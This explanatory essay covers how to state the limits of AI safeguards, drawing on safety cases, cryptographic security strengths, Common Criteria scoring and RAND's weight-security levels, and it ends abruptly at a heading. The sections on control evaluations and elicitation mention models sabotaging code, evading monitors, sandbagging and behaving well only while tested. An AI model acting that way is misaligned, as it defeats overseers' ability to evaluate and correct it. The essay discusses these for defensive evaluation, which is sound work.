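# Stating the Capability Range Over Which an AI Safety Measure Remains Valid

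## What it means for a safeguard to hold up to a limit

In AI safety, a safeguard is any measure for preventing or detecting harm from an AI system. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter user inputs and model outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious activity, and test untrusted models in sealed environments. They test a safeguard by having someone try to defeat it, and the result depends a lot on who tries. A filter that stops a casual user who spends an afternoon on it may fail against a funded team that spends a month. Monitoring that catches one model's sabotage may miss sabotage by a more capable successor. Stating the capability range over which a safeguard remains valid means saying how strong an attacker, or how capable a model, it can face before the evidence no longer shows that it works.

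### The adversary as part of the environment

Such a declaration usually belongs in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since adopted them for cars, health care and high-rise buildings. AI researchers have borrowed their definition from a British defence standard, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which requires a contractor to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, quotes this wording in *Safety cases at AISI*.

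The limit is stated at the end of that phrase. Evidence that a lorry is safe on tarmac does not show that it can safely ford a river. The ministry therefore has contractors record the assumptions and limitations on safe use, and revisit the safety case if service records show that someone is operating the system outside them. Its guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), lists a changed operating environment among the events that call for a revision.

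Just as a lorry's environment consists of loads, gradients and temperatures, a chatbot filter's environment consists of people's attempts to get past it. A safety case for the filter is therefore incomplete unless it states how capable those people are. The defence standard already includes part of this idea, since it requires contractors to consider cyber security wherever unauthorised electronic interactions, including deliberate ones, might contribute to a failure. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute applies the idea directly to AI, advising developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, which threat actors they have in mind and what they are assuming.

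The borrowing from engineering is imperfect. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains. One likely reason is that an attacker can read about a safeguard, fail to defeat it, and return with another method, whereas a gale of a given force puts the same load on a bridge every year. A limit on adversary strength therefore needs a date. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) ties an AI safety case to a "deployment window", which a developer could extend only after regulators had reassessed the system. Feakins and colleagues would go further. They object that AI safety cases mostly justify a system at release, while engineers in other industries maintain the case from early design until decommissioning.

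### What makes an adversary strong

Adversary strength has six parts: skill, time, money, access, knowledge of the safeguard, and number of attempts. Skill covers both the harmful subject, such as biology or hacking, and jailbreaking, the craft of writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Money buys accounts, computing power and other people's help. Access ranges from an ordinary chat account, to permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on one's own data), to possession of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up). Someone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Knowledge of the safeguard includes knowing what a filter detects and being able to see when it has been triggered. The number of attempts matters both for each attacker and across all attackers.

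To make a limit usable, researchers put values on these parts. For example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

The parts of an adversary's strength can partly substitute for one another. For example, money can buy skill, and a leaked description of a filter can save weeks of probing. Because the substitution is imperfect, adversaries can't be ranked on a single scale. One is clearly stronger than another only if it is at least as strong on every part and stronger on at least one. An expert with ten hours and an amateur with five hundred have no obvious ranking, so a safeguard that has held against the amateur may still fail quickly against the expert. The description "robust to novices" specifies only one of the six parts.

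### Tested limit, claimed range and margin

The tested limit is the greatest adversary strength that a safeguard has withstood in testing. The claimed range is the span of adversary strength or model capability over which the developer says the safeguard holds. The margin is the distance from the current adversary or model to the end of the claimed range.

Suppose a developer adds a filter to a chatbot to block instructions for making a toxin. The developer pays 20 people with no training in biology or jailbreaking to try to beat the filter, and gives each of them an ordinary account and 40 hours. Nobody gets a usable answer. In terms of time, the filter's tested limit is 40 hours of work by one novice.

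Suppose the developer believes that real novices give up after about 10 hours. If it claims that the filter holds for 30 hours, the margin is 20 hours, all of which the 40-hour trial covers. If it claims 80 hours, the margin grows to 70, but the trial covers only the first 30 of those. For the other 40, the developer is guessing that the filter would hold as it did earlier. An attack that takes 60 hours to develop would not have appeared in the trial. Engineers can extrapolate beyond a bridge's tested load because they understand how steel behaves under heavier loads, but nobody has a comparable theory of how filters behave under more ingenious prompts.

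Twenty failures out of twenty is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If one such novice in a hundred could beat the filter in 40 hours, all 20 members of a group would still fail about 82% of the time (0.99^20). Even if 14% of novices could do it, about one group of 20 in every 20 would fail completely. If the chatbot were released to a thousand equally determined novices, a success rate of one in a hundred would mean about ten successes, any one of which may end up on a public forum.

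| Part of adversary strength | What the trial covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | People untrained in biology and jailbreaking | A biology graduate; a practised jailbreaker |
| Time | Up to 40 hours each | Attacks that need longer to put together |
| Money | No budget for the attack | Buying a working jailbreak or hiring help |
| Access | One ordinary account each | Many accounts, fine-tuning, stolen weights |
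| Knowledge of the safeguard | What a novice can infer from being blocked | An insider's description; a method published later |
| Number of attempts | 20 people, 800 hours in all | Thousands of users who share what works |

The trial also covers only one model, one version of the filter and one set of harmful requests. A developer that changes any of these needs a reason to think the result still holds.

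The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it commit to including a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for gains in capability after the assessment, errors in the assessment itself, and people or models circumventing or disabling the safeguards. The Code does not specify how wide the margin should be. Signatories must choose one "appropriate for the systemic risk" and justify it, so two companies with the same evidence could choose quite different margins.

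### Two kinds of adversary

The adversary in the filter example is a person misusing the model. That person can become more capable without learning anything, because once an expert posts a jailbreak, any novice who finds it can use it. The AI Security Institute counts new methods of circumventing safeguards among the outside developments that can change what users get from a model, along with new agent frameworks, the software that lets a model carry out long tasks in many steps. AI tools help attackers too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite security analyses in which AI companies found criminals and state-associated groups using AI in cyber operations. A novice with a capable assistant can do things that a novice could not do a few years earlier, so a tested limit defined in terms of "novices" will gradually overstate what the filter can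 withstand if it doesn't specify which tools they had.

The other adversary is the model itself. A company might let a model write much of its code and, worried that the model will slip in hidden flaws, have a second model read everything the first one writes. The AI Security Institute notes that researchers disagree widely about whether sufficiently capable models will try to subvert such measures. If they do, the adversary is as strong as the model is capable, and it gets stronger with each release. Bengio and colleagues report that in the year or so before February 2026, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from ones that take a human programmer under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour. Evidence that a monitor held up against the older agents therefore does not establish that the same monitor will hold up against the newer ones.

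Developers get more warning of changes in the model than of changes in the population of human attackers. They cannot control when the attackers change, and may learn of a new jailbreak only when someone uses it. Because they choose the model's release date, they can test it first. However, Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and a model that recognises a test could behave well only until the test ends.

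### Red teams, control evaluations and elicitation

A red team is a group of people or models that a developer pays or instructs to try to defeat a safeguard, so that the developer learns of its weaknesses before an attacker does. The 20 novices in the filter example were a red team. A red team's failure counts in the safeguard's favour only if the team could have succeeded, so the AI Security Institute asks for a positive argument that its members were capable and well-incentivised. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes giving the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort, and keeping it separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. Extra advantages raise the tested limit above the expected attacker's capability, which provides evidence for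 the margin. In the filter example, the developer could have given the novices a description of how the filter works.

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold if the model itself were trying to defeat them. Evaluators assume the model is hostile, as Clymer and colleagues (2024) recommend. A red team works out the best strategies available to a model trying to cause a catastrophe, then checks whether any of them succeeds with the safeguards in place. In the coding example, the red team might instruct the model to hide a flaw and count how often the monitor misses it. The designers have to specify the setting, the safeguards and the restrictions on the red team, such as whether it may refine its jailbreaks over repeated tries. A monitor that holds against a red team allowed one blind attempt has a much lower tested limit than one that holds against a team allowed a hundred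 attempts with feedback.

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability during testing. A model that fails a task when asked plainly may manage it with a better prompt, software tools, more computing time per answer, or further training. The Code of Practice requires testers to keep the gap between measured and full ability small and to match what potential misusers could achieve, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Clymer and colleagues (2024) regard training on worked demonstrations of the task as the best method then available. If a model still fails after that, it very probably cannot do the task, at least by the strategies in the demonstrations. Testers must also account for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. Poor elicitation leads them to underestimate both how much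 a model could help a misuser and how well it could attack its own safeguards.

### Inability arguments and safeguard arguments

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it cannot do the harm in question. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, define inability as the claim that a system is "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". Alternatively, the developer can concede that the model could do the harm and argue that something prevents it, which is a safeguard argument. (Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument when the obstacle lies outside the model. They file a model's trained resistance to jailbreaks under trustworthiness.)

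Goemans and colleagues work through an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer starts from the easiest routes to serious harm, such as a technically minded non-expert looking for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. It picks test exercises that stand in for the real task and checks whether the model raises the non-expert to the level of the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". If it does not, the non-expert probably can't carry out harder attacks with the model's help either. The argument stops holding once the model is capable enough to pass the exercises. A new model may pass them, and so may the old one once somebody writes better software around it. Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams will probably not find the best such software, so developers must argue either that future improvements will be small or that they can track them and reassess.

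A safeguard argument holds only up to a certain strength of adversary. Developers turn to it when they can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause the harm. In 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests had not proved that the models could help, but an inability argument requires ruling this out, so the companies could no longer rely on one for this risk. Many companies now specify in advance the levels of ability, called capability thresholds, at which stronger safeguards are required.

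The two limits can move independently when a person is misusing the model, because jailbreaks may spread while the model stays the same, but when the model itself is the adversary, a single gain in ability moves both. If a model becomes able to copy itself off a company's servers, the developer can no longer argue that it lacks that ability, and the same skills may help the model evade the monitor meant to stop it. A developer that planned to rely on safeguards once the inability argument failed may then find that it tested them only against a weaker model.

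## Stating the limit as an amount of computation, as cryptography does

Cryptographers state the limit of a cipher as the amount of computing it would take to break it. This claim covers every attacker with less computing than that, including attackers whose methods nobody has thought of yet. The trial with 20 novices could show only how a filter fared against those novices. If AI developers could make claims like the cryptographers' about their safeguards, they would not have to guess who might attack or how.

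### A claim about every attacker

In the standard definition, a scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker running for time t succeeds with probability above ε. The attacker can be any algorithm, and t is the number of computing steps it takes. What counts as success depends on the scheme. Against a cipher, it might be finding the secret key. Against a digital signature scheme, which lets people prove that a message came from them, it is producing a valid signature without the key.

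A 128-bit key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2^128 possible keys. Suppose the best attack on a cipher is to try keys one after another. An attacker who tries 2^80 of them succeeds with probability 2^80/2^128 = 2^-48, or about one in 280 trillion. Such a cipher has 128 bits of security. More generally, a scheme has k bits of security if t/ε is at least 2^k for every attacker, where t is the attacker's work and ε is the probability of success. In the key search above, halving the work also halves the probability of success, so the ratio stays the same.

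A limit on computation covers most of the six parts of adversary strength at once. Skill needs no separate limit, because the definition covers every algorithm, however ingenious. Time, money and number of attempts all convert to computing steps, which can be added up across attackers. If a million attackers try 2^80 keys each, they try about 2^100 in total, and their joint chance of success is about one in 270 million. Cryptographers handle knowledge by assuming that the attacker knows everything about the design except the key, and they specify access separately, for example by letting the attacker choose messages and see them encrypted.

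The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, uses 56-bit keys, so there are 2^56, or about 7 × 10^16, possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a purpose-built machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It could have tried them all in a little over nine days, and it found the right one after 56 hours. A machine trying 10^18 keys a second, about 11 million times as fast, would exhaust DES in 0.07 seconds. The same machine would need about 10^13 years, roughly 800 times the age of the universe, to try 2^128 keys.

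Designers usually publish a family of schemes indexed by a security parameter, a number that sets the key size. Raising it adds a little work for honest users and a great deal for attackers. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), for example, encrypts data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key gives the user about 40% more work, but trying every key takes 2^128 times as long.

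The best argument for a numerical limit is that it lets a developer calculate the safety margin and choose how large to make it. If the largest attacker anyone expects in the next 30 years could perform 2^90 operations, a 128-bit cipher leaves a margin of 2^38, a factor of about 275 billion. Outsiders can also refute a numerical claim. Anyone who publishes an attack that takes 2^100 operations has shown that the cipher has at most 100 bits of security, not 128.

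### What a reduction proves

Nobody can test every algorithm, so a claim about all of them needs other support. Many schemes have a proof called a reduction, which shows how to turn any attack on the scheme into a way of solving a well-studied mathematical problem. One such problem is finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Even a completely new attack would therefore provide a way to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for years.

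Converting an attack into a solver usually loses some efficiency. Suppose that solving the problem takes 2^128 operations, and that the solver built from an attack succeeds only once for every 2^30 times the attack does. The proof then rules out only attacks that take fewer than about 2^98 operations. A designer who wants the proof to guarantee 128 bits of security has to use larger keys.

A reduction assumes, without proving, that the underlying problem is hard. Cryptographers believe the problem is hard because many people have tried and failed to solve it, and they set key sizes by the best known method of solving it. The proof or the accompanying choice of parameters can also contain mistakes. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents look for attacks on published constructions, and eight of the constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims.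 In every case the fault was in something built on the hard problem, rather than in the problem itself. One of these constructions was a commitment scheme, the digital version of a sealed envelope, which the sender could open to reveal any message.

The proof also covers only a particular definition of success and a particular kind of access for the attacker. An attacker can copy the key off a disk or exploit a programming error without solving any mathematical problem. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found such errors in several major cryptographic libraries. So even in cryptography, a security claim holds only in a given environment, as a safety case does.

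### End dates for security strengths

Attackers' computers get faster, so cryptographers attach dates to their numbers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards, publishes a table of security strengths with the years through which each is acceptable. The table below combines the dates from the current edition, *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker, 2020), with the machine that tries 10^18 keys a second. RSA, a widely used public-key scheme, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. It needs longer keys for the same strength because factoring a number is much faster than trying every key of that length.

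| Security strength | RSA key length | Time to try 2^k keys at 10^18 a second | NIST status for protecting new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 1,024 bits | 14 days | Disallowed |
| 112 bits | 2,048 bits | 165 million years | Acceptable through 2030 |
| 128 bits | 3,072 bits | 10^13 years | Acceptable, no end year |
| 256 bits | 15,360 bits | 4 × 10^51 years | Acceptable, no end year |

Even a strength that would hold out for 165 million years may need to be retired, because the margin has to absorb better methods as well as faster machines, and some data must stay secret for decades. NIST's *SP 800-131A Transitions and Related Implementation Guidance* (Roginsky and Vassilev, 2015) cited advances in factoring, attacks on the widely used SHA-1 algorithm, and the fall of DES as reasons why 80 bits was no longer enough.

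Users have had plenty of notice, since an older version of the table, reproduced in *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012), already set 2030 as the last year for 112-bit strength. NIST (2025) proposed removing the time frames from the key-management guideline and referring readers to a companion document on retiring algorithms. The 2020 guideline was still current in 2026, according to the consultancy Encryption Consulting. A draft revision of the companion document, NIST's *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024), would raise the minimum from 112 to 128 bits at the end of 2030. Until NIST finishes that revision, the 2019 version by Barker and Roginsky, which has the same title, remains in force.

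Quantum computers complicate these dates, because a large enough one could factor numbers so quickly that RSA would fail at every practical key length. In 2024, NIST therefore published its first post-quantum standards, for algorithms meant to withstand such machines. Its draft transition plan from the same year would disallow RSA and similar schemes after 2035, whatever their strength. The draft also relaxed the older deadline for 112-bit signatures. According to text quoted by NAESB, a North American energy standards board, NIST intended to deprecate these signatures after 2030 instead of disallowing them, because organisations would be busy moving to post-quantum algorithms then. Deprecated algorithms remain usable, at some risk to the user.

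NIST's Regenscheid (2026) presented the same 2030 and 2035 dates in March 2026, with 128-bit symmetric ciphers such as AES remaining approved. In October NIST replaced the draft with a final report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026). An executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish the transition, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

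### Gradual erosion and sudden failure

Between revisions of the table, cryptographers track how close attacks are to the limit by publicly attacking weaker versions of each system. For RSA, they try to factor larger and larger numbers. Teams factored a 512-bit number in 1999, a 768-bit number in 2009 and an 829-bit number in 2020, which took about 2,700 core-years of computing. Someone with a 2,048-bit key can see from these records how fast attackers have been gaining. For AES, researchers attack versions with fewer rounds. Against the 10-round cipher, the attacks that are clearly faster than searching through the keys reach seven rounds, which leaves a margin of three.

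Records of this kind don't help predict when somebody will find a flaw in the underlying mathematics. NIST had been reviewing SIKE, a post-quantum scheme, since 2017 and advanced it to the fourth round of its selection process in July 2022. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core, and the largest in less than a day, using a theorem published in 1997. Longer keys would not have made SIKE secure, because the computation the attack needs grows only slowly with key length.

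An end date is a sensible response to erosion because users can plan their replacement years ahead. It is little use against a flaw like SIKE's, where the remedy is to have an alternative ready. In November 2026, after AI models had begun to find attacks themselves, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. The panel advised organisations to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and to build systems in which they can replace any one scheme quickly.

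### Whether AI changed any stated strength in 2026

The clearest case is HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. After 18 months of evaluation, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* listed it among the schemes that advanced. Mythos Preview then found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The person supervising it was not an expert in lattice cryptography and gave mostly organisational advice.

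Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, measure the attack in gates, the elementary logic operations of a computer. The number of gates needed to break HAWK-512 fell from 2^150 to 2^108, a factor of more than four trillion. NIST puts a full search for an AES-128 key at about 2^143 gates, so HAWK-512 went from well above that benchmark to far below it. For HAWK-1024 the number fell from 2^288 to 2^182. Neither attack is practical, but Anthropic recovered keys for the small HAWK-256 in a few hours on one server. The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, rates HAWK-512 at 108 bits at most, against a target of 128, and speculatively at as few as 81. HAWK stopped being a NIST candidate on 29 July, the day after Anthropic announced the attack, according to the slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026).

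Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could halve the scheme's bits of security. They did not know whether anyone could find such a symmetry, but Mythos found one. HAWK's designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but small keys were much of the scheme's appeal.

AES fared better. Mythos made the best attack of its type on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster, which cost that weakened version about 8 to 10 bits of security. The attacker still has to obtain 2^105 encrypted messages of their own choosing, which is far from practical, and the three-round margin is intact. Aumasson suggests that the failure to find a stronger attack may matter more than the speed-up. Less studied ciphers may be more vulnerable. Anthropic reports that, for 13 of the 24 rounds of the LEA cipher, Mythos turned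 an attack needing 2^86 operations into one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five AI models each broke between six and 12 full-strength schemes in the harder tier of CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks.

The November finding concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm whose running time, for some problems on such lattices, grows as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component. This is much slower than exponential growth. When n doubles from 256 to 512, 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^512, while n^(log₂ n) rises only from 2^64 to 2^81. But the formula omits large factors in the exponent, and CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations on even the smallest versions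 of the two standards. The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding components.

This result is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as n grows without limit, so it doesn't weaken any key now in use. But it undermines the belief that structured lattices are as hard to attack as unstructured ones. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, tells users of the standards to change nothing for now, but thinks cryptographers should reassess their strengths. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards, but urged a faster transition and a review of its projections. CIRG also mentions that OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve a basic logic problem, and that this had led to slightly subexponential attacks on structured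 lattices that don't need a quantum computer.

So AI lowered the stated strength of a candidate standard, and NIST has not announced a lower figure for any standard in use. More reductions may follow. According to Matishak and Martin, US agencies disclosed on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries that affect some deployed systems but pose no immediate and widespread threat. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government has not said which systems. He adds, citing Reuters, that the National Security Agency has already made the companies halt their AI research on cryptography. If attacks stay secret, users cannot tell that a published strength is out of date.

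### How far the analogy reaches

A developer writing a (t, ε) statement for a chatbot filter could easily define ε as the chance that an attacker gets a usable answer, but t has no agreed unit. Computing steps are a fair measure of effort for a program that generates thousands of prompts, but not for a person who thinks up a clever way to disguise a question. Hours and dollars suit that person better, though an expert can do more in an hour than a novice. Computation seems a natural unit again when the model itself is the adversary, but two models trained with equal computing power may differ a lot in their ability to deceive a monitor.

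Cryptographers can also calculate how long it would take to guess a key blindly, because only one key in 2^128 is correct, and they can measure every cleverer attack against that figure. By contrast, nobody knows what share of all possible prompts gets past a given filter. The share might be tiny overall but one in ten among prompts written in a style the developer never tried.

AI safeguards also lack a hardness assumption. A reduction for a filter would have to show that anyone who beat it could also solve some problem that experts had long failed to solve, and nobody has found such a problem for the filters that companies use. Without a reduction, the developer has no proof that covers all attackers and can vouch for the filter only against the kinds of attackers it has tested. A filter has no security parameter either. The developer can make it stricter, which also blocks more legitimate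 users, but can't calculate how much harder the attacker's job becomes.

Supporters of the analogy can reasonably reply that practical ciphers don't meet this standard either. AES has no reduction to a famous hard problem. People trust it because cryptanalysts have tried and failed to break it for a quarter of a century, and Mythos produced about a billion tokens of output on the problem without threatening the full cipher. A red team's failure to defeat a filter is the same kind of evidence. On this view, the two fields differ in degree, and AI developers could narrow the gap by testing harder and for longer.

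The reply is right that confidence in both fields rests on failed attacks, but the evidence from those failures accumulates much better in cryptography. AES has been the same public algorithm since 2001, so an attack that failed in 2005 is still evidence of its security. AI companies replace their models and filters far more often, and they tend to keep the details private, so fewer outsiders can attack them properly. Cryptanalysts can also learn about the full ten-round cipher by attacking a seven-round version. Testers could weaken a filter on purpose, but they have no theory that relates the strength of the weakened filter to that of the full one. The designers of AES also proved that two main families of attack known at the time cannot get far beyond a few rounds.

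Two rounds of expert review of the HAWK scheme missed an attack that an AI model then found in 60 hours. The reviewers' failure to break the scheme was therefore poor evidence of what a different kind of attacker could do. Similarly, a filter that has withstood only human red teams may fail against other kinds of attacker.

AI developers could adopt cryptography's habit of reporting failed attacks without needing a proof or a common unit. CIRG asks AI companies to publish their failed attacks on ciphers as well as the successful ones, with the methods and effort behind each. A developer could do the same for its own safeguards, also stating the version of the filter, the attackers' skills and access, and the date after which it would no longer rely on the result. The report would list particular attackers who failed, and the developer would still have to argue which other attackers they represent.

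## Stating the limit as a class of attacker

Another way to state a safeguard's limit is to sort attackers into classes, such as hobbyists, criminal gangs and intelligence agencies, and say which classes it stops. Readers can then also see which attackers the claim leaves out. Safe makers have worked this way for decades. In the US, a TL-30 rating means that testers with common hand and power tools failed to get through the safe's door in 30 minutes of working time.

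### Scoring an attack under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria (2022) is an international standard that laboratories use to evaluate the security of products such as smartcards and firewalls. Evaluators look for ways to attack the product and score each attack for attack potential, which is the effort an attacker needs to make it work. They give points for five factors, with more points for more demanding attacks. Elapsed time is the time needed to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out. Expertise is general technical skill, while knowledge of the target is information about the particular product. Window of opportunity is the access the attacker needs, including how many copies of the product. Equipment ranges from free downloads to specially built machines.

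Suppose a company keeps a model's weights behind a security gateway, and an evaluator finds an attack with these requirements:

| Factor | Range of points | What the attack requires | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Seven weeks | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | A design document shared under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
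| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | Two weeks of access to the gateway | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several bespoke types) | An elaborate attack program, written for the purpose | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **24** |

The evaluator then looks up the total. A score of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. This attack scores 24, which puts it within reach of a High attacker, so the gateway fails at the top assurance level, which requires resistance to High attackers. It can still pass at the next level down, which requires resistance to Moderate attackers, provided the evaluator finds no working attack that scores below 20. A buyer who sees that level on the certificate knows that a High attacker may be able to get in.

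Adding up the points can give very different attacks the same score. An attack that needs critical design secrets (11) and a proficient person (3) scores 14, as does one that needs an expert (6), a month (4) and specialised equipment (4). Both are rated Moderate, but a company with disgruntled engineers has more reason to worry about the first. According to the standard, nobody has mathematically proven the point values, and some technologies may need different ones.

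Smartcard evaluators already use a different scoring scale from the general method's. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, compares the two. The general method gives up to 8 points for expertise, whereas the smartcard method gives up to 7 for the expertise needed to find an attack and up to 6 for the expertise needed to use it. Separate scores would suit AI filters too, since finding a jailbreak takes far more skill than copying one.

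A certificate provides little evidence about attackers even slightly above the claimed class. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) does not require evaluators to test whether such attackers could exploit a suspected weakness. The evidence also becomes outdated quickly, so evaluators should repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass before the final evaluation report.

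### RAND's security levels for model weights

The scale that AI developers cite comes from RAND, a US research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which deals with the theft of weights, defines five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. An SL3 system, for example, can probably stop an OC3 attacker.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
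|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited security expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4, leading cyber institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
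| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

To decide which defences each level needs, the researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from phishing to armed break-ins. They rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. A defence against a method generally belongs in the lowest level whose matching class could plausibly use it. The experts agreed more about the three weaker classes than about the two stronger ones, partly because state operations often stay secret for years. RAND's wording for the top level is correspondingly cautious. It describes an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

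Each rating applies to a single operation, and RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. If a company's defences stop 95% of OC4 operations and it faces ten independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). The most capable states can each run more than 100 such operations a year, though not all against one company.

Several organisations now use the scale. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends it from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an attempt to write requirements for its top level. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommends RAND levels for models that reach particular capability thresholds, which is different from claiming to have met them. Anthropic's security standard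 lists RAND's work among the guidance to follow "where appropriate", but Anthropic did not give its own security measures an SL number when it described them in May 2025. RAND did not write the levels as a compliance standard, so a company that claimed one without an outside audit would be relying on its own assessment.

### Included and excluded attackers in Anthropic's ASL-3

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) instead lists which attackers it is meant to stop and which it is not. It requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees who pose only a "basic" insider risk, and state-sponsored groups using broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic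 specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated" or state-compromised insiders.

Anthropic left out the state programmes and the ten or so groups because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reason depends on the model's abilities, so it might not hold for a stronger model even if the attackers stayed the same. It also covers only the thieves' own use of the weights. A state group that gained nothing from the model could still sell the weights or lose control of them, and a terrorist group might then obtain them without breaking into Anthropic.

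The boundary looks like RAND's line between OC3 and OC4, but RAND and Anthropic treat insiders differently. RAND's OC3 includes insiders with significant access, such as a senior member of the research team. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition requires no special skill. A system could therefore meet ASL-3 but not SL3, because ASL-3 does not require it to stop a trusted researcher from stealing the weights.

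According to Anthropic's policy changelog (Anthropic, 2026), the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May 2025. Anthropic then widened the exclusion, in the same month that it first applied ASL-3. Because the policy named classes of attacker, outsiders could see exactly which ones the company had dropped, which they could not have done if it had promised only "strong security".

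In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which introduced regular public risk reports, and by late May the policy had reached version 3.3. The company's summaries of these versions do not mention a new list of included and excluded attackers. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 label, and its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, places Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 protections, including controls against the theft of its weights.

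There, the company also uses classes to describe people who might misuse a model. For existing types of chemical and biological weapons, it considers individuals and small groups with limited resources. For novel weapons, it considers moderately resourced attackers, such as teams with expert backing. A model can therefore have one limit for people who might steal it and another for people who might misuse it through an ordinary account.

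### When AI tools move attackers between classes

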